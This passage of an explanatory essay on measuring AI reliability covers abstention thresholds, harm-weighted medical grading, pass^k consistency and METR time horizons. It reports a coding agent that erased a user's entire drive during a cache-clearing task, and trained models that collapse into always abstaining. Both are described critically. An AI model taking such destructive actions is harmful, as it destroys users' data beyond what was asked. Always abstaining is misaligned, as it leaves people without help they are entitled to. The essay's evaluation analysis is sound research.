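Stating the target in the prompt helped little. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model still answered 79% of the time, and 43% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the model's judgment of its own answers, with its confidence adjusted on 500 other questions, let through only 20% of the answers, of which 23% were wrong. The best method was a selector, a copy of the model trained separately on 8,000 labeled examples to recognize the original's mistakes. It let through 31% of the answers, of which 14.5% were wrong.

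The selector didn't transfer well to a second collection, NQ-Open. There it let through about one answer in ten, and 43% of those were wrong. Its average score was −0.012, slightly below the zero it would have scored by never answering.

Some of those "wrong" answers may have been right, because the automatic grader accepted only answers that matched a reference list. A human reviewer, helped by ChatGPT, checked 150 responses and found that 40 of the 62 the grader had marked wrong were correct. The sample was not random, so this proportion doesn't apply to the whole test. Correcting just the reviewed cases moved the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is too close to zero to say whether answering was worthwhile.

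In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on questions and training strengthens whatever earns a high reward. None of the three variations reliably improved the results. Raising the target threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of TriviaQA questions answered by only about two percentage points. The drop was about the same in a version whose training reward had ignored the stated threshold, so a model can evidently abstain more without following the threshold it was given.

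Part of the difficulty may come from the training method. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, 0 for an error and an amount c in between for a fallback. The fallback could be abstaining, undoing changes or handing the task to someone else. In principle, the system should then try whenever its chance of success is above c.

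The first test used a small maze-solving network that could head for a goal or take an easy path to a safe square. With c at 0.3 or higher, one standard training method soon produced a network that always went to the safe square. With c at 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that occurs during training. Once the network almost always goes to the safe square, it rarely reaches the goal, so it gets almost no signal that reaching it would earn more reward.

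Arora and colleagues replaced the average reward with

(1 − c) log(probability of success) + c log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. So if success becomes very rare, the first term pushes harder to restore it, whereas the ordinary reward would let it disappear.

On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, this method with c = 0.8 reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 percentage points. For many users that would be an excellent trade-off. But the model trained in the ordinary way was right at most 20.9% of the time, so the cautious one was right at most 17.8% of the time and abstained on at least 73% of the problems. When it did answer, it was right about two thirds of the time at best, below the 80% needed to justify answering when abstaining earns a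 reward of 0.8. Under the original reward, it earned at most about 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have earned by always abstaining.

Never answering repeatedly scores better than answering in these experiments because the questions are hard and the penalties for wrong answers are high. That doesn't make a model that never answers useful. Developers learn more from the separate shares of right, wrong and declined answers than from any single score, and they can use those shares to calculate a score with whatever penalty suits their product.

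### Objections to penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are closer to real use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) uses such a test to evaluate systems that look up documents before answering. It subtracts 4 points for an error, so answering raises the expected score only above 80% confidence, but it doesn't tell the systems about the penalty. The result measures how cautious each product is as shipped, while a test with a stated penalty measures how cautious it can be on request, and a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

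Someone also has to choose the penalty. Kalai and colleagues would ideally base it on the harm an error does in use, but they consider that impractical because the harm varies with the question, the product and the user. They argue that even an arbitrary target is fair as long as the model is told what it is. That is true for comparing models, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model would do at her own target, unless the testers report results for several targets, including hers.

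The more serious limitation is that every wrong answer loses the same number of points. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less harmful than making up an elevator's capacity, and that overstating the capacity is worse than a small mistake in someone's homework. Under a penalty of 3, each of these errors loses 3 points. The penalty separates errors from abstentions but still weights all errors equally, as accuracy does.

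Scoring an abstention at zero likewise assumes that saying nothing does no harm. That is fine for a trivia question, but a patient with chest pain who gets no advice may be worse off than one who gets advice with a minor mistake.

### Grading medical advice by harm

Medical researchers have tried to grade harm directly. In *First, Do NOHARM* (2025), Wu and colleagues collected 100 real cases across ten specialties in which primary-care doctors had asked specialists for advice. For each case they listed things a doctor might do next, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to an emergency room, for a total of 4,249 options. Physicians rated how appropriate each option was and how much harm could come from doing it or leaving it out. The researchers then checked which options each of 31 language models recommended.

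The worst of the 31 models gave medical advice with the potential for severe harm in 22% of cases. About 77% of the harmful errors were omissions, in which a model failed to recommend something the patient needed. A test that didn't penalize omissions would have missed most of these errors.

The models' safety scores correlated only moderately, between 0.61 and 0.64, with their scores on existing benchmarks of knowledge and ability. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the two kinds of test would rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about 28% or 29% of the time. Knowledge clearly helps, since a model can't recommend a test it has no information about, but a hospital that chose between models by exam score would often choose the less safe one.

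Some of the disagreement must be noise, because 100 cases is a small sample for distinguishing 31 models. Grading by harm corrects how errors are weighted, but 100 cases are still far too few to measure rare disasters.

### Succeeding every time

With agents, a single success rate also hides how failures are spread across tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on requests from simulated customers of a shop or an airline. It runs each task several times and reports pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds on all k attempts. If pᵢ is the chance of success on task i, then pass^k is the average of pᵢ^k over all tasks.

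Two agents with the same 90% average success rate can differ in how consistently they complete a given task. If the first agent has a 90% chance of success on every task and its attempts are independent, its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding at a task eight times in a row, is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If the second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90%. A company could find out which tasks the second agent can't do and give those to a person, but this wouldn't work for the first agent because it might fail at any task.

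The real agents fell in between. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, succeeded on about 61% of attempts in the shop, and its pass^8 was below 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and very unreliable on others.

Raising an agent's observed success rate to the kth power overestimates pass^k on average. If an agent succeeds on 8 of 10 attempts at a task, this method gives 0.8^4, or about 0.41, for pass^4. The unbiased estimate is the share of all possible sets of four of those attempts that contain only successes, which is 70/210, or one third.

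Coding tests often report pass@k, which has a similar name but measures something very different: the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For the agent with an equal 90% chance on every task, pass@8 is 99.999999%. That number is relevant if a program can check the attempts and discard the bad ones before they do anything, but not if a mistake takes effect immediately, such as a refund sent to the wrong customer.

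### The gap between 50% and 80%

METR, a research organization, measures how long a task an AI agent can handle. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, has the agent attempt the same ones, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success as the time people need increases. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

In December 2025, METR originally estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at 27 minutes. The figures for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max were 2 hours 42 minutes and 32 minutes, so the model with the much longer 50% horizon had a slightly shorter 80% horizon. The estimates are too uncertain to say that either model was ahead (the 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from under 2 hours to over 20), and METR has since revised its set of tasks. The tenfold gap between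 Claude Opus 4.5's two horizons is harder to dismiss.

The right horizon to use depends on how bad a failure is, and the confidence-target formula connects the two. Suppose a completed task gains 1 unit and a failed one loses L units. Handing the task to the agent is worthwhile when its chance of success is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% at L = 1 and 80% at L = 4. Somebody who can easily throw away a bad draft could reasonably use the 50% horizon or an even longer one. But if a failure loses four times what a success gains, the user should have trusted Opus 4.5 with tasks of up to about half an hour, not five hours.

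If a failure costs 99 times as much, she needs the 99% horizon. Extending the same curve for Opus 4.5 would put that horizon at about seven seconds. This estimate shouldn't be taken literally, because a curve with only two adjustable parameters can fit well around 50% and be far off at 99%. But it does show that a 50% horizon of several hours is a poor guide to work in which nearly every attempt has to succeed.

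Newer models have longer horizons, but success rates and reliability don't necessarily improve at the same pace. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) split reliability into consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, predictability of failures and severity of errors. They measured 14 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small improvements in reliability. Training can improve reliability in some settings. Arora and colleagues applied their method to Minesweeper, where a wrong move can't be undone, and the trained model won more often and made fewer errors.

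### Damage that the score leaves out

All of these measures rely on the tester being able to recognize a success. An automatic check usually covers only what the task asked for. SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, counts a change to a program as a success if the program then passes a set of unit tests, which are short checks of particular functions, even if the change breaks something that those tests don't cover.

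An incident in December 2025 shows that an agent can do serious damage during a minor task. According to Tom's Hardware, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, wanted to clear the cache of an app he was building. The agent ran the delete command on the top level of his D: drive instead of the cache folder, erasing the whole drive and bypassing the recycle bin. He had turned on a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking first. The account comes from the user, who published a recording of his conversation with the agent, and Google said it was investigating.

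Nobody was scoring the agent that day, but it would have passed the obvious check of whether the cache was gone.

Errors like this can account for most of the expected harm without changing the score. Suppose an agent completes 95% of its tasks, and each failure causes 1 unit of harm. The agent also deletes files in one out of every 1,000 completed tasks, causing 5,000 units of harm each time. Its score is 95% with or without the deletions. The failures cause an average of 0.05 units of harm per task, and the deletions cause 0.95 × 0.001 × 5,000 = 4.75 units, about 99% of the total.

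A tester can catch some of this by comparing everything in the test environment before and after the task. *τ-bench* requires its customer database to match the intended final state exactly, so an agent that issues the right refund but also cancels another customer's order fails. This works because each *τ-bench* task has one correct final state. A request such as "tidy up this project" allows many acceptable changes, so somebody has to decide which changes were unacceptable. The comparison also misses anything that has left the environment, such as an email to the wrong person.

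An incomplete check does more harm once developers train on it. Arora and colleagues rank a success above a fallback and a fallback above an error, and a program decides which occurred. If that program had looked only at the cache, it would have given the full reward of 1 to the agent that wiped the drive and less to an agent that stopped to ask for confirmation.
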